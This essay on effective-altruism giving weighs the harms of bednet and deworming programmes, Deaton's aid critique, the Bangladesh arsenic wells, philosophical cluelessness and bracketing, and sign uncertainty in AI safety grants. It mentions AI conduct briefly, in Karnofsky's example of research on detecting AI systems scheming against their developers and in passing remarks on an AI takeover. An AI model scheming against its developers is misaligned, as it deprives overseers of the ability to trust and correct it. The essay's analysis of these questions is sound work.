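Distributing bednets unequally could cause resentment, but GiveWell has seen very little evidence of conflict. The campaigns it funds try to reach every household and allocate nets by the number of residents. Mosquitoes that a treated net repels might also bite the neighbours instead. However, researchers in western Kenya found that people without nets were better protected if they lived within about 300 metres of households with them, because the nets had reduced the number of mosquitoes.

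Campaigns also take up the time of officials and health workers. GiveWell estimates that every $1 million the Against Malaria Foundation spends in Uganda uses about $47,000 of the government's resources, which the government would otherwise have spent on much less effective things. This lowers GiveWell's estimate of the programme's value by only about 0.2%. The cost figures come from a study of one district in Malawi in 2012, but even if they were several times too low, the reduction would still be small.

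Larger and more permanent programmes can do more damage in this way. Erika Deserranno, Aisha Nansamba and Nancy Qian studied a charity in Uganda that recruited its own village health workers. The charity's arrival improved care in villages that had no government health worker. But where one was already working, the charity often hired that person away, the village got less care in total, and infant mortality rose. A net campaign is much less likely to have this effect because it borrows staff for days or weeks every few years.

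### Deworming and the risk of achieving nothing

Deworming programmes give schoolchildren tablets that kill intestinal worms, usually without testing each child first, because a tablet costs far less than a test. The case for them depends heavily on one experiment. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer's *Worms* (2004) covered 75 primary schools in western Kenya with about 30,000 pupils. The schools formed three groups, which began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001, so the later groups served as a comparison for the earlier ones. Treatment cut absence from school by about a quarter but did not improve test scores. Untreated children seemed to benefit as well, since fewer worm eggs were reaching the soil.

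In 2015 a team of epidemiologists published a reanalysis that started a dispute known as the worm wars. After they corrected a programming error, the evidence of a benefit to schools three to six kilometres away disappeared. In a second paper they used methods more common in medicine. They found that attendance still improved when they combined the two years of data, but the evidence was weak when they analysed each year separately. They also warned that pupils and staff knew which schools were getting the tablets. Miguel, Kremer and their colleague Joan Hicks replied that the benefits to treated schools and their close neighbours remained after the correction, and that splitting the data reduced statistical power.

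Miguel and Kremer's team kept following the pupils and found that, about 20 years after the programme began, those who had received two to three extra years of deworming spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour than the comparison group. The margins of error were wide, and it is hard to explain how tablets that left test scores unchanged could raise earnings by so much. GiveWell calls the effect implausibly large and notes that the area had unusually many worms. It discounts the result by 87%, which would reduce a 13% gain to about 1.7%. The tablets cost so little that even a gain this small can justify the programme.

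The sceptics' best evidence is Cochrane's 2019 review, which covers 50 trials with about 84,000 participants, plus one Indian trial with more than a million children. The reviewers concluded that deworming all children in an area does not appear to improve their height, haemoglobin, thinking, school performance or survival. Supporters answer that many of the children in these trials had light infections or none, which lowers the average effect. Kevin Croke, with Hicks, Miguel, Kremer and Eric Hsu, pooled the trials differently and found an average weight gain of about 0.13 kg.

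The same trials give an upper limit on how harmful the tablets can be. In the Indian trial, the death rate between ages one and six was 5% lower with deworming (confidence interval from 11% lower to 2% higher). Common side effects are stomach ache, nausea and headache, which usually pass within a day or so. Serious ones are rare. Four children under three choked to death on tablets during an Ethiopian campaign in 2007, and the World Health Organization advises staff to crush tablets for small children. The drugs can also cause seizures in people with undiagnosed tapeworm larvae in the brain. Worms in livestock have become resistant to related drugs, and worms in people could too.

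In August 2022 GiveWell removed its four deworming charities from its list of top charities because of a new rule that a top charity must be very likely to have a substantial effect. It had not found new evidence of harm or lowered its estimate of the charities' average value. The main risk with deworming is that it has almost no effect. A donor who gives $100,000 to it could easily waste the money, but is very unlikely to leave the children worse off.

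### Whether charities under-report harm

In a March 2024 Wired article, *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Leif Wenar accused GiveWell of leaving many well-known side effects out of its calculations, such as people fishing with bednets and robbers killing people for charity money. He said that an honest GiveWell front page would show the deaths it believes it has caused as well as the lives it believes it has saved. If he is right, premise 2 may look strong only because nobody has counted the harms.

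GiveWell answered that it does take side effects into account and that most of the information in the article was already on its website. Other replies compared the size of the harms with the benefits. The economist John Q (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people*, called the fishing problem trivial next to the lives that malaria programmes save. He added that even if a trillion dollars of aid to Africa since the end of colonial rule had achieved only one extra year of life per person, that would be a billion years of life. He thinks the same gain would cost at least $50 trillion through medicine in rich countries.

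A commenter on Wenar's *Open letter to young EAs* objected that his tests ask readers to picture the victims of action and never the more numerous victims of inaction. The commenter compared this to putting people off vaccines by dwelling on rare side effects. Wenar himself compares aid to a drug with known side effects, and does not claim that it fails. In the same passage, which one of John Q's readers quotes, he writes that responsible giving "means accepting well-known risks of harm".

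The request for openness is reasonable, and some of Wenar's opponents accept it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his response, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejected much of the essay but agreed that evaluators should disclose harms and include them in their estimates. GiveWell's list of its own mistakes includes failing to publish all its relevant research on programmes, a problem it says has continued since 2016. It also admits that it has given less attention to checking whether its predictions about nets came true than to making them.

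Fishing with bednets is a small test of whether the uncounted harms are large. Wenar was right that GiveWell's 2023 report left the harm from fishing out of its model. GiveWell looked again, partly because of the criticism, and concluded that this harm reduces the value of its net campaigns by just under half a percent. Someone who distrusts GiveWell's judgement could fairly ask an outsider to repeat the estimate.

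### Aid and accountable government

Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel Prize in economics, accepts that health aid has saved millions of lives, but he worries that aid also does political harm that no trial of nets could detect. In *The Great Escape* (2013) he argues that a government that depends on taxes has to keep its citizens reasonably satisfied, while one that depends on foreign donors can neglect them. Aid may therefore weaken the institutions that would eventually have ended poverty. He has extended this argument to health, saying that Rwanda's president could use falling child mortality to attract the aid that sustains a repressive government.

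Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, reads Wenar as arguing that aid from a distance predictably distorts local incentives and power at the expense of the worst off. He adds that South Korea became rich within a generation and that foreign charity was not a main cause. He still supposes that GiveWell does more good than harm. South Korea's history is a good reason to look for better ways of ending poverty, but it doesn't show that bednets make any country poorer.

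Comparisons between countries conflict on whether aid weakens political institutions. *The Curse of Aid*, a 2008 paper by Simeon Djankov, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol, found that countries that received more aid tended to become less democratic. In 2016, Sam Jones and Finn Tarp examined a later period and found a small positive effect on political institutions. Donors often send more money to countries in trouble, so it is hard to tell what the aid itself caused. Studies also disagree about whether health aid displaces government spending. A 2010 study in The Lancet estimated that governments cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received, but Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data two years later and found that the result depended on a few unusual observations.

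Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak tested one part of Deaton's argument more directly in Bangladesh, where they studied a sanitation programme that reached randomly chosen villages. When people could not tell who was responsible for the programme, they gave their local leader some of the credit. The extra credit vanished once the researchers told them that charities had run the programme with outside money. This suggests that charities can easily guard against misplaced credit by saying clearly who paid.

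Nets are also unlikely to make a government less dependent on its citizens. The Against Malaria Foundation sends nets, and it is much harder to pay soldiers or supporters with nets than with cash. A $6 net covers nearly two people for around three years, so a campaign is worth roughly $1 per person per year, or about 0.2% of national income in a country as poor as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Deaton's argument applies much better where aid pays for a large share of the government's budget. The combined effect of many such programmes still deserves some weight. GiveWell is unsure whether its funding leads others to expect more of that funding and spend less of their own money.

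### The tube wells of Bangladesh

None of the harms so far comes close to cancelling the benefit of nets, except perhaps in a few fishing villages. But a health programme can seem very successful for 20 years before people discover that it has poisoned some of those it was meant to help.

In the 1970s many children in Bangladesh were dying of diarrhoea that they caught from ponds and rivers. UNICEF and the government began to sink tube wells, narrow pipes that draw cleaner water from underground. Families then paid for millions more, and by the late 1990s almost the whole rural population was drinking well water. Much of it contained arsenic, which occurs naturally in the shallow sediments. Nobody had routinely tested for it, and British geologists who checked about 150 wells in 1992 did not look for it. Officials confirmed the contamination in 1993.

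A national survey later estimated that about 35 million people were drinking water above the country's limit for arsenic, which is five times the World Health Organization's guideline. Allan Smith, Elena Lingas and Mahfuzar Rahman called it the largest mass poisoning of a population in history. Arsenic causes skin lesions after some years and cancer and heart disease after decades. Sara Flanagan, Richard Johnston and Yan Zheng estimated in 2012 that arsenic was causing about 43,000 deaths a year.

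Even so, the wells may not have done net harm. Erica Field, Rachel Glennerster and Reshmaan Hussam studied families whom campaigners had persuaded to abandon contaminated wells. Many went back to more distant or dirtier water, and child mortality in those families rose to 27% above that of neighbours whose wells were safe. The wells had apparently been saving many children, and it is hard to say whether that outweighs the deaths from arsenic.

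The case does show that health aid doesn't automatically have a bounded downside (a worst plausible result that is small compared with the expected benefit). In a second example, Egyptian health workers treated schistosomiasis, a worm disease, with courses of injections from the 1950s to the 1980s, often reusing syringes that they had not sterilised properly. They spread hepatitis C so widely that Egypt came to have the highest rate of infection in the world.

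Today's top programmes are less likely to cause slow harm of the kind tube wells did, though trials alone would not have been enough to show this. A two-year trial of tube wells that counted child deaths would probably have looked like a clear success, because arsenic takes so long to kill. Trials are best at detecting harms that are quick or that affect many people. For slow harms, a donor has to rely on long experience with the same product. People have slept under pyrethroid-treated nets since the 1980s, and doctors have prescribed the main deworming drugs for about as long. Chlorfenapyr has a much shorter record on nets, so it deserves closer monitoring.

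Monitoring helps if it measures the right thing. GiveWell explains that after a campaign, independent partners of the Against Malaria Foundation survey a sample of households to find out whether people still have their nets and sleep under them. These surveys would not detect slow poisoning or a shrinking fishery unless someone had thought to check for it. In Bangladesh, two decades passed before anyone tested the tubewells for arsenic. Regular visits at least give staff a chance to hear about problems they weren't looking for.

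Programmes are also easier to correct when each round of exposure is short. A net protects for about two years, and a deworming tablet leaves the body within days. If researchers discovered a danger, funders could choose a different net for the next campaign or stop handing out the tablets. A tube well, by contrast, supplies water for many years, and its owners may have no safe alternative. Insecticide resistance is an exception, because it outlasts the nets that caused it and spreads beyond the people who used them. The downside of nets and deworming seems small because of what people have learned about these products over 40 years, so a donor can't assume the same of a newer health programme.

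## Whether the long-run effects of either kind of giving can be predicted

The studies behind premise 2 follow people for about 20 years at most. A child saved by a bed net may live for another 60 years and have children and grandchildren. If a donor counts all these effects, the measured benefit may be a small part of the total, and nobody knows whether the rest is good or bad. This objection does not make AI safety funding any safer, but if donors cannot tell whether either kind of giving does more good than harm overall, that uncertainty alone cannot be a reason to prefer one of them.

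### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* starts with the trivial act of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which sperm fertilises an egg. A different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do is partly a result of the decision to help. These effects do not fade, because each generation contains more people whose existence depends on the act. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out, just as someone who repeatedly tosses a coin, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, is unlikely to end up where they started. Their average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to 80 after 10,000.

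Nobody can know whether helping the lady will do more good than harm in the long run. Greaves thinks this need not trouble people who act on expected value, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. People should give both stories the same probability, so the two cancel out, leaving only the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Such effects may still trouble people who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which is the basis of the "paralysis argument". *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

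In complex cluelessness, the possible effects do not come in matching pairs. Greaves gives three conditions for a choice between two acts:

1. There are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of the first act would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are also reasons to think that those of the second act would tend to be substantially better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

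Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. The arguments that its long-run effects are good differ in kind from the arguments that they are bad, so the donor cannot treat the two sides as symmetric and give each 50%. She suggests that such a donor should perhaps hold a range of probabilities rather than one, with the donation looking good at one end of the range and bad at the other. She accepts that a sceptic may be right that a rational donor simply settles on a best guess and acts on it. In a podcast interview, she said that she still followed GiveWell's recommendations in her own giving.

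### More people and more farmed animals

Greaves's example concerns population. Saving a child adds one person to the population for several decades, unless the parents respond by having fewer children. David Roodman, who reviewed the evidence for GiveWell in 2014, concluded that where couples already limit family size, each child saved leads to nearly one fewer birth. Where they do not, as in Niger and Mali, births fall by less and the population grows. Women in the Democratic Republic of Congo still have about six children on average, so nets there probably increase the population.

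A larger population may put more strain on farmland, water and the climate and make politics less stable. It also brings more workers and inventors, and on some moral views an extra happy life is good in itself. Greaves thinks a donor can't be confident that overpopulation would do more harm than the nets do good, but can't rule it out either.

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum tried to reduce this doubt by calculating the effect of nets on the climate. The calculation assumed a programme large enough to save 2% of Congo's people, leaving the population 1% larger. The extra people would emit about 0.12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 2.4 million over 20 years. But less malaria would also make the country richer and perhaps more stable, which could help it to mine lithium for electric cars. The contributor guessed that this would avoid about 10 million tonnes of emissions.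 On these figures the nets help the climate, but they harm it if the lithium guess is more than about four times too high. The contributor meant only to show that people can reduce their uncertainty, but the example also shows how easily one speculative link can determine whether the estimated effect is good or bad.

The effect on farmed animals is also disputed. People saved by nets will eat meat, eggs and fish for decades, and many farmed animals live badly. Suppose each person saved eats two factory-farmed chickens a year for 60 years, and each chicken lives for six weeks. That is 120 chickens and about 14 years of chicken life, compared with 60 years of human life. If the country becomes rich and each person eats 25 chickens a year, the totals are 1,500 chickens and about 173 years. These numbers are invented, but the overall effect does depend on future incomes and farming methods, and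 on how much a chicken's suffering counts. Farming also takes land from wild animals, and having fewer of them could be a benefit if, as some people believe, their lives contain more suffering than pleasure.

Better data would reduce the uncertainty about diets, but a donor cannot learn from a survey how many chickens matter as much as one child. A donor who gives animals no moral weight can ignore the effect of diets on animals.

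### Friederich's reply

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that donors can answer the worry about bednets once they make it precise. He relies on a distinction, from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward, between sensitive and insensitive causes. A cause is insensitive if it would still have had its effect in many other circumstances. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, and smoking causes cancer in people with very different lives. A cause is sensitive if small changes elsewhere would have prevented the effect. If a man exists only because someone helped an old lady across the road, his existence also depended on countless other events that day. Friederich therefore thinks it arbitrary to single out the help as the cause, and unreasonable to hold the helper responsible for what the man does.

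Simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive causes, while complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive ones, because people can only have reasons to expect an effect if its link to the cause is fairly regular. Friederich allows exceptions, such as a traveller at an unmarked fork who may have no reason to prefer either road, though her choice will reliably decide whether she catches her boat.

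Friederich then considers three things that someone worried about bednets might mean. One is a general fear that saving lives in poor countries will lead to ecological collapse. William Vogt predicted such a collapse in 1948, as did Paul Ehrlich in 1968. Since then life expectancy has risen, extreme poverty and child mortality have fallen, and the predicted catastrophes have not happened, largely because farming technology improved. He thinks donors can study this evidence and reach a considered view.

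The worry might instead be that nets do systematic harm where the charity works. Researchers can look for such harm because it should recur. Friederich points out that GiveWell has looked for it and found none likely to outweigh the benefits.

Someone might worry that a particular bed net will save a child who becomes a brutal military leader. That would require a long series of coincidences, so Friederich classes the worry as simple cluelessness and sets it aside.

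His reply works well for a donor who cares about the next few decades, but much less well for one who cares about the next few centuries. We cannot tell from the record since 1968 whether population growth is harmless or will do harm later. Studying side effects one by one also misses any that nobody thinks to look for, as happened with the arsenic in Bangladesh's wells.

Some effects may be too small to measure and still matter a great deal. *Axiological Cluelessness (2025)*, a preprint about the value of the long-term future, quotes a restricted estimate by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill that 100 trillion people are still to come. On that estimate, raising or lowering humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion matters as much as 100 lives, more than five times the 18 lives that $100,000 of nets saves directly. No study of a malaria programme could detect whether it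 had raised or lowered the chance of survival by that much.

### Trying to shape the far future

Greaves responds to complex cluelessness by choosing actions, such as efforts to prevent human extinction, for their long-term effects from the start. Friederich argues that this does not avoid the problem, because such efforts are prone to backfire.

His main example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The research is supposed to show whether the method is feasible, inform politicians and lead to a plan that is carried out. But politicians who think they have this option may do less to cut emissions, so the research could increase warming. The particles would also change rainfall. Each of these causal links is fairly regular, but their combined result is very hard to predict. Researchers can check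 a malaria charity's past work for side effects, but testing geoengineering is itself risky, because even a small trial could weaken the will to cut emissions.

Friederich's AI example is that trying to outcompete less careful developers could create powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Critics say something close to this happened with Anthropic. Friederich adds that merely drawing attention to a neglected danger can show malicious people a way to do harm, and that cutting nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting. He admits there may be ways to reduce extinction risk without these drawbacks, but finds it hard to name any.

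He claims only that a donor who gives up on bednets because of complex cluelessness will face more of it when giving to AI work, not that people should stop trying. If humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, or if decisions about AI will fix a civilisation's values for millions of years, he thinks there are plausibly excellent ways to do good by working on those problems.

This contrast has a problem as a defense of premise 2. Friederich doubts geoengineering research because several regular causes interact in ways nobody can foresee. Malaria control affects population, incomes, land use and politics, and over a century those effects interact too. His contrast is most convincing over periods short enough for researchers to check the results.

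### Whether a surviving future would be good

Even if a donor knew that an AI safety grant would make human extinction less likely, whether it did good or harm would still depend on whether the future it protected was worth having. *Axiological Cluelessness* notes that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that people's lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Forecasts of far simpler matters fail much sooner. Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years testing political and economic experts, found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

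The preprint considers the case where people know nothing about how good the distant future will be. It then treats good and bad futures as equally likely, so the expected value of everything after the near future is zero. Reducing extinction risk is then valuable only for saving the people alive when the catastrophe would have happened. The preprint concludes that, in this case, reducing extinction risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

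Both steps are open to question. Equal probabilities suit a case of simple cluelessness, but here people have reasons on both sides. People generally try to improve their own lives, and have often succeeded, but they have also built factory farms. On Greaves's account, conflicting reasons like these do not justify equal probabilities.

The comparison with health charities also depends on how much AI safety funding reduces risk. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life, $1 billion would save about 180,000 people. With more than 8 billion people alive today, $1 billion of AI safety work would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.002 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could easily believe that the work would do this. Because the calculation counts only people alive today, doubt about the distant future does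 not by itself make bednets the better choice, but the donor still has to believe that the work reduces the risk instead of raising it.

AI systems that matter morally would complicate this further. If they replaced humanity, they might live well, which would make the loss smaller than if an asteroid killed everyone. They might also feel nothing, and then the civilisation they built would be good for no one. A future under human control could contain vast numbers of AI workers, and if they can suffer, their treatment could matter more than anything that happens to people. Each possibility changes the value of preventing an AI takeover, and some could make preventing it harmful overall. Bednet donors face the same doubt to a lesser degree, since the children they save will also help to shape that future.

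### Jesse Clifton's resignation

In 2025, doubts of this kind led Jesse Clifton to resign as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The organisation works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, many of them involving AI. Clifton had believed for six years that this was the most important work in the world, but he had become increasingly convinced that he was clueless about whether attempts to reduce s-risks would lower expected suffering or raise it.

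He stayed on part-time, mainly to help with the handover, and took a second part-time job at the funder Polaris Ventures, where he would lead grantmaking on animal welfare and help with AI grants. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be worthwhile by his own values, but he was not confident that it avoided the same problem.

The other researchers on the organisation's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board still favoured the earlier priorities. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said they took the arguments seriously. They agreed that long-term effects are hard to predict, that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, and that it is harder to be sure of doing good when the outcomes one hopes to prevent are so unlikely. They remained convinced that the work should continue, and planned to use these doubts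 and recent advances in AI to refine the strategy.

Refining the strategy is a good response if some projects are much less open to this doubt than others. If Clifton is right, it is unclear how anyone would identify them. The split among people who knew the work well is some evidence that the argument deserves attention, but does not show who is right. The conceptual researchers had probably thought about cluelessness the most, but people who spend years on an abstract argument can also overrate it.

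### Effects that nobody has thought of

One of those researchers, Anthony DiGiovanni, has developed the argument furthest. A gambler knows what the possible results are, even if the odds are unclear. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness (2025)*, one of a series of posts by DiGiovanni, argues that people trying to improve the whole future are in a worse position, because they have not even conceived of many of the futures that matter. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sums up the argument in three premises:

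1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, there is no such reason for either action.
3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences, across all of space and time, is that coarse.

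It follows that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. This undercuts the impartial case for bednets as much as the case for AI safety funding. DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, since people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. A donor could buy nets out of compassion for children who are ill now, without claiming that this improves the future as a whole.

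DiGiovanni supports the third premise by pointing to past considerations that reversed people's view of what does good. Early warnings about AI may be an example, since they seem to have helped create frontier labs. One critic doubts that this was a real reversal and guesses that most of the people involved had always thought their work might do harm.

Some critics argue that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new effect changes what a person should expect of those still undiscovered, so there is no reason to think the good and bad ones balance exactly. Robi Rahman responds that people who know which way their estimates are biased should correct them. DiGiovanni replies that the evidence points in several directions and it is unclear what the overall correction should be. Others argue that people's guesses are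 at least slightly better than chance, as good forecasters have shown on political questions. But those forecasters could improve by checking their answers, which nobody has been able to do for guesses about the next million years.

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum published competition entries critiquing the argument. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* says that judging acts by their effect on total expected welfare makes a hard task harder, and that people should start with the reasons for and against particular acts. Another entry argues that the first premise assumes one contested view of what it means to be impartial. A third is about where to draw the line between decisions people understand well enough to trust their best guess and decisions on which they should suspend judgement. DiGiovanni draws it where the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to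 fill in missing details. This test is principled, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

One reader found it hard to believe that impartial people have no reason even to learn more before they act. DiGiovanni had argued that research can change which plans a person notices and so lead to a worse one, and that saving money can mean missing an urgent opportunity. The same risks exist when someone researches which car to buy, yet few people would conclude that they have no reason to read reviews. DiGiovanni's argument works only if such risks are far harder to weigh when the goal is to improve the whole future, which its critics doubt.

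### Bracketing

Another response is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a formal theory. The donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom it is clear which option is better in total. If the same option is better for every such group, the donor should choose it. If the better option differs between groups, the theory does not settle the choice.

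Suppose that $100,000 of bed nets would save 18 children, and that choosing the nets over an AI safety grant could cost future generations up to 1,000 lives or save them up to 1,000. Counting everyone, the nets could turn out anywhere from 982 lives worse than the grant to 1,018 lives better, so the donor is clueless about which to choose. If the donor leaves future generations out of the count, the nets are better by 18 lives.

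An AI catastrophe could also kill people alive today, including children sleeping under bed nets, so the verdict depends on how the donor believes the grant would affect those people. This invented example counts each group as a single unit.

| Lives the AI grant saves among people alive today | Advantage of nets, counting these people and the 18 children | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −12 | AI grant |
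| Between 5 and 30 | −12 to +13 | None |
| Between −20 and 30 | −12 to +38 | Nets |

In the middle row, the grant is clearly better for people threatened by AI and the nets are clearly better for the children, but it is unclear which is better for the two groups together. In the bottom row, the grant might cause deaths, so the donor is clueless about its effect on people threatened by AI, sets them aside, and considers only the children.

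Bracketing therefore favours bednets when it is unclear whether the AI grant would do more good than harm even for people alive today, however large the possible benefit. If the grant might save 3,000 people instead of 30, but might still cause 20 deaths, bracketing would still favour nets. Supporters of premise 3 may welcome this, but many others will think it absurd to ignore a possible gain of 3,000 lives because of a possible loss of 20.

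Critics also object that the verdict depends on how the donor divides people into groups. If the donor groups the 18 children with all their descendants, doubt about the descendants makes the effect on the whole group uncertain, and the nets lose their advantage. Treating each person separately does not solve the problem. Almost any choice changes who is born, so each option has its own set of happy people who would exist only if the donor chose it. Each set counts in favor of its own option, and the theory gives no verdict.

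Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing up the effects of a donation by region of space and time rather than by person. A region in the far future might contain happy people whichever option the donor chooses, so the donor can be clueless about which option is better for that region and set it aside. But Clifton concedes that regions do not seem to matter morally in themselves, and it would be odd if a donor's duty to buy nets depended on grouping effects by place.

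Each option must also have some chance of being better for future people than the other. In the paper's example, a donor chooses between bednets and granting wishes to sick children. The chance of exhausting the world's resources is 30% with the wishes and between 30% and 80% with the nets. With these figures, the nets are never better for future people and may be worse, so by the paper's definitions the donor cannot set future people aside, and the theory recommends neither option. If the range started at 20%, the theory would recommend nets, which is the paper's intended result.

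Because bracketing can set aside different people in each comparison, it can also rank three options in a circle, with each ranked above the next. A donor who followed such a ranking might make a series of swaps and end up with something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the donor rule out any plan that would lead to such a loss, then compare the remaining plans as wholes. They are not confident that their method handles new information well, which matters for a donor deciding whether to pay for more research before giving.

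Under bracketing, a donor still has to count the predictable side effects of saving lives. If bed nets reliably lead to more chickens in cages over the next few decades, a donor who cares about chickens has to include that effect. Effects on wild animals might make the total unclear again. Such a donor could reasonably decide to fund work that helps farmed animals directly, instead of nets or AI safety, which is close to the choice Clifton made.

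## What an uncertain sign does to the expected value of a grant

A donor who finds bracketing too strange can take the simpler approach of making a best guess about each option and choosing the one with the highest expected value. This donor accepts only the weak reading of premise 3, on which a chance of harm matters because it lowers the expected value. Doubt about the sign of a grant's effect can greatly lower the grant's expected value, even when the doubt barely changes the chance of harm.

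### From 60/40 to 51/49

For AI safety grants, it helps to separate the chance that a grant matters from the chance that it then does good. Let *q* now be the chance that the grant changes the outcome at all, and *p* the chance that it helps if it does. Let *L* be the benefit if it helps and *H* the harm if it hurts. Then

EV = *q*[*pL* − (1 − *p*)*H*].

If the possible benefit and harm are the same size, this simplifies to *qL*(2*p* − 1).

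For the invented grant used earlier, *q* is 50%, *p* is 60%, and *L* and *H* are both 200 lives. If *p* drops to 51%, the chance of causing deaths rises only from 20% to 24.5%, but the expected value falls from 20 lives to 2. The value depends on the gap between *p* and 1 − *p*, which shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.

At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life, $1 million of bednets saves about 180 people. An AI safety grant of the same size beats that if *qL* is above 900 lives at 60/40, or above 9,000 lives at 51/49. If the comparison is with vitamin A supplements, which GiveWell puts at $3,500 per life, both thresholds rise by more than half.

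An AI catastrophe could kill far more than 9,000 people. If *L* is the 8 billion people alive today, the grant beats the nets when *q* is above one in 9 million at 60/40, or one in 900,000 at 51/49. Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety spending has a 1% chance of deciding whether such a catastrophe happens, and that each $1 million contributes equally. Then *q* is one in 100,000 and *qL* is 80,000 lives. The grant saves an expected 16,000 lives at 60/40 and 1,600 at 51/49, both far more than the nets save. But at 50.1/49.9 it saves an expected 160, slightly fewer than the nets, and at 49.9/50.1 it causes a net 160 deaths in expectation.

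Nobody can estimate *p* to a tenth of a percentage point. Defenders of AI safety funding are right that enormous stakes still matter when the odds are close to even. But a donor who calculates that a grant is worth 1,600 lives is relying on a one-point margin above even odds, and that margin usually comes from intuition.

The harm may also differ in size from the benefit. A grant breaks even when *p* = *H*/(*L* + *H*). If the harm would be 1.5 times the benefit, the break-even point is 1.5/2.5, or 60%, so a grant with 60/40 odds has an expected value of zero. The table gives the expected value as a multiple of *qL*.

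| Chance of helping, if the grant matters | Harm half the benefit | Harm equal to the benefit | Harm 1.5 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

At 51/49 odds of benefit versus harm, the relative size of the harm matters more than anything the donor is likely to learn about *p*. If the harm is half the benefit, the grant's expected value is about 13 times what it would be if the two were equal. If the harm is 1.5 times the benefit, the expected value is clearly negative.

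Which of these is more realistic depends partly on how dangerous the donor thinks AI already is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% believes that a grant could remove at most 10 percentage points of risk but could add up to 90. Someone who puts it at 90% believes the reverse. This makes little difference to ordinary grants, which can raise or lower the risk only slightly. It matters more for the rare grant that could change the course of AI development, such as one that helps start a frontier lab.

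### Karnofsky and Wiblin on the odds

In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky whether someone with a well-defined AI safety project could be reasonably confident of doing good, with odds of perhaps 60/40, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Wiblin himself thought that, looking back in 20 to 50 years, the odds for work on interpretability, alignment and security would be nearer 60/40, but 51/49 sounded more realistic to him over a billion years.

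Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for people with narrower aims, but said that most people who go into AI want to improve the very long run. For that goal, he thought the odds were worse than 51/49. He said that people tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are, and that the odds get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small positive number, as they discover more considerations.

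He gave the example of research on detecting whether an AI system is scheming against its developers. The research might excite people enough that they try it instead of another approach. If it fails and the other approach would have worked, the researchers will have done tremendous harm. Most AI work also has some influence on policy, and most policies either centralise power over AI or spread it, so he put the chance that a policy is harmful at close to 50%. He thought global health has less of this problem because nearly everyone in it wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever someone is trying to do.

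The two men's odds apply to different values of *L*, which is roughly the number of people alive today if the donor looks 50 years ahead, but includes everyone who might ever live if the donor looks billions of years ahead. Counting the 100 trillion future people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate makes *L* 12,500 times as large, while moving from 60/40 to 51/49 makes the grant only a tenth as valuable. The longer view would lower the grant's value only if *p* came within about 0.0008 percentage points of 50%. Combining 51/49 odds with 8 billion lives, as in the calculation above, is therefore harsher on AI safety than Karnofsky's remarks justify. On the longer view, though, the nets' long-run effects count too, so the 180 lives they save directly are no longer the right benchmark.

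Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most valuable cause to work on, but not by "orders and orders of magnitude", because doubt about the sign offsets so much of the advantage. Under the formula, with equal stakes, a grant that is certain to help if it matters is worth 50 times as much as one with 51/49 odds of helping rather than harming, and 500 times as much as one with 50.1/49.9 odds.

A donor who strictly maximised expected value would choose AI safety even if it were only slightly better, at least until the best grants had all the money they could use. Karnofsky does not reason so strictly. He distrusts the philosophical frameworks people use to compare AI with global poverty, and he would not tell someone with an incredible opportunity in global poverty to drop it for mediocre AI work. He recalled people saying it was completely nuts for anyone who understood AI to work on GiveWell,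 but he thinks GiveWell's success later brought a lot of benefits for AI safety.

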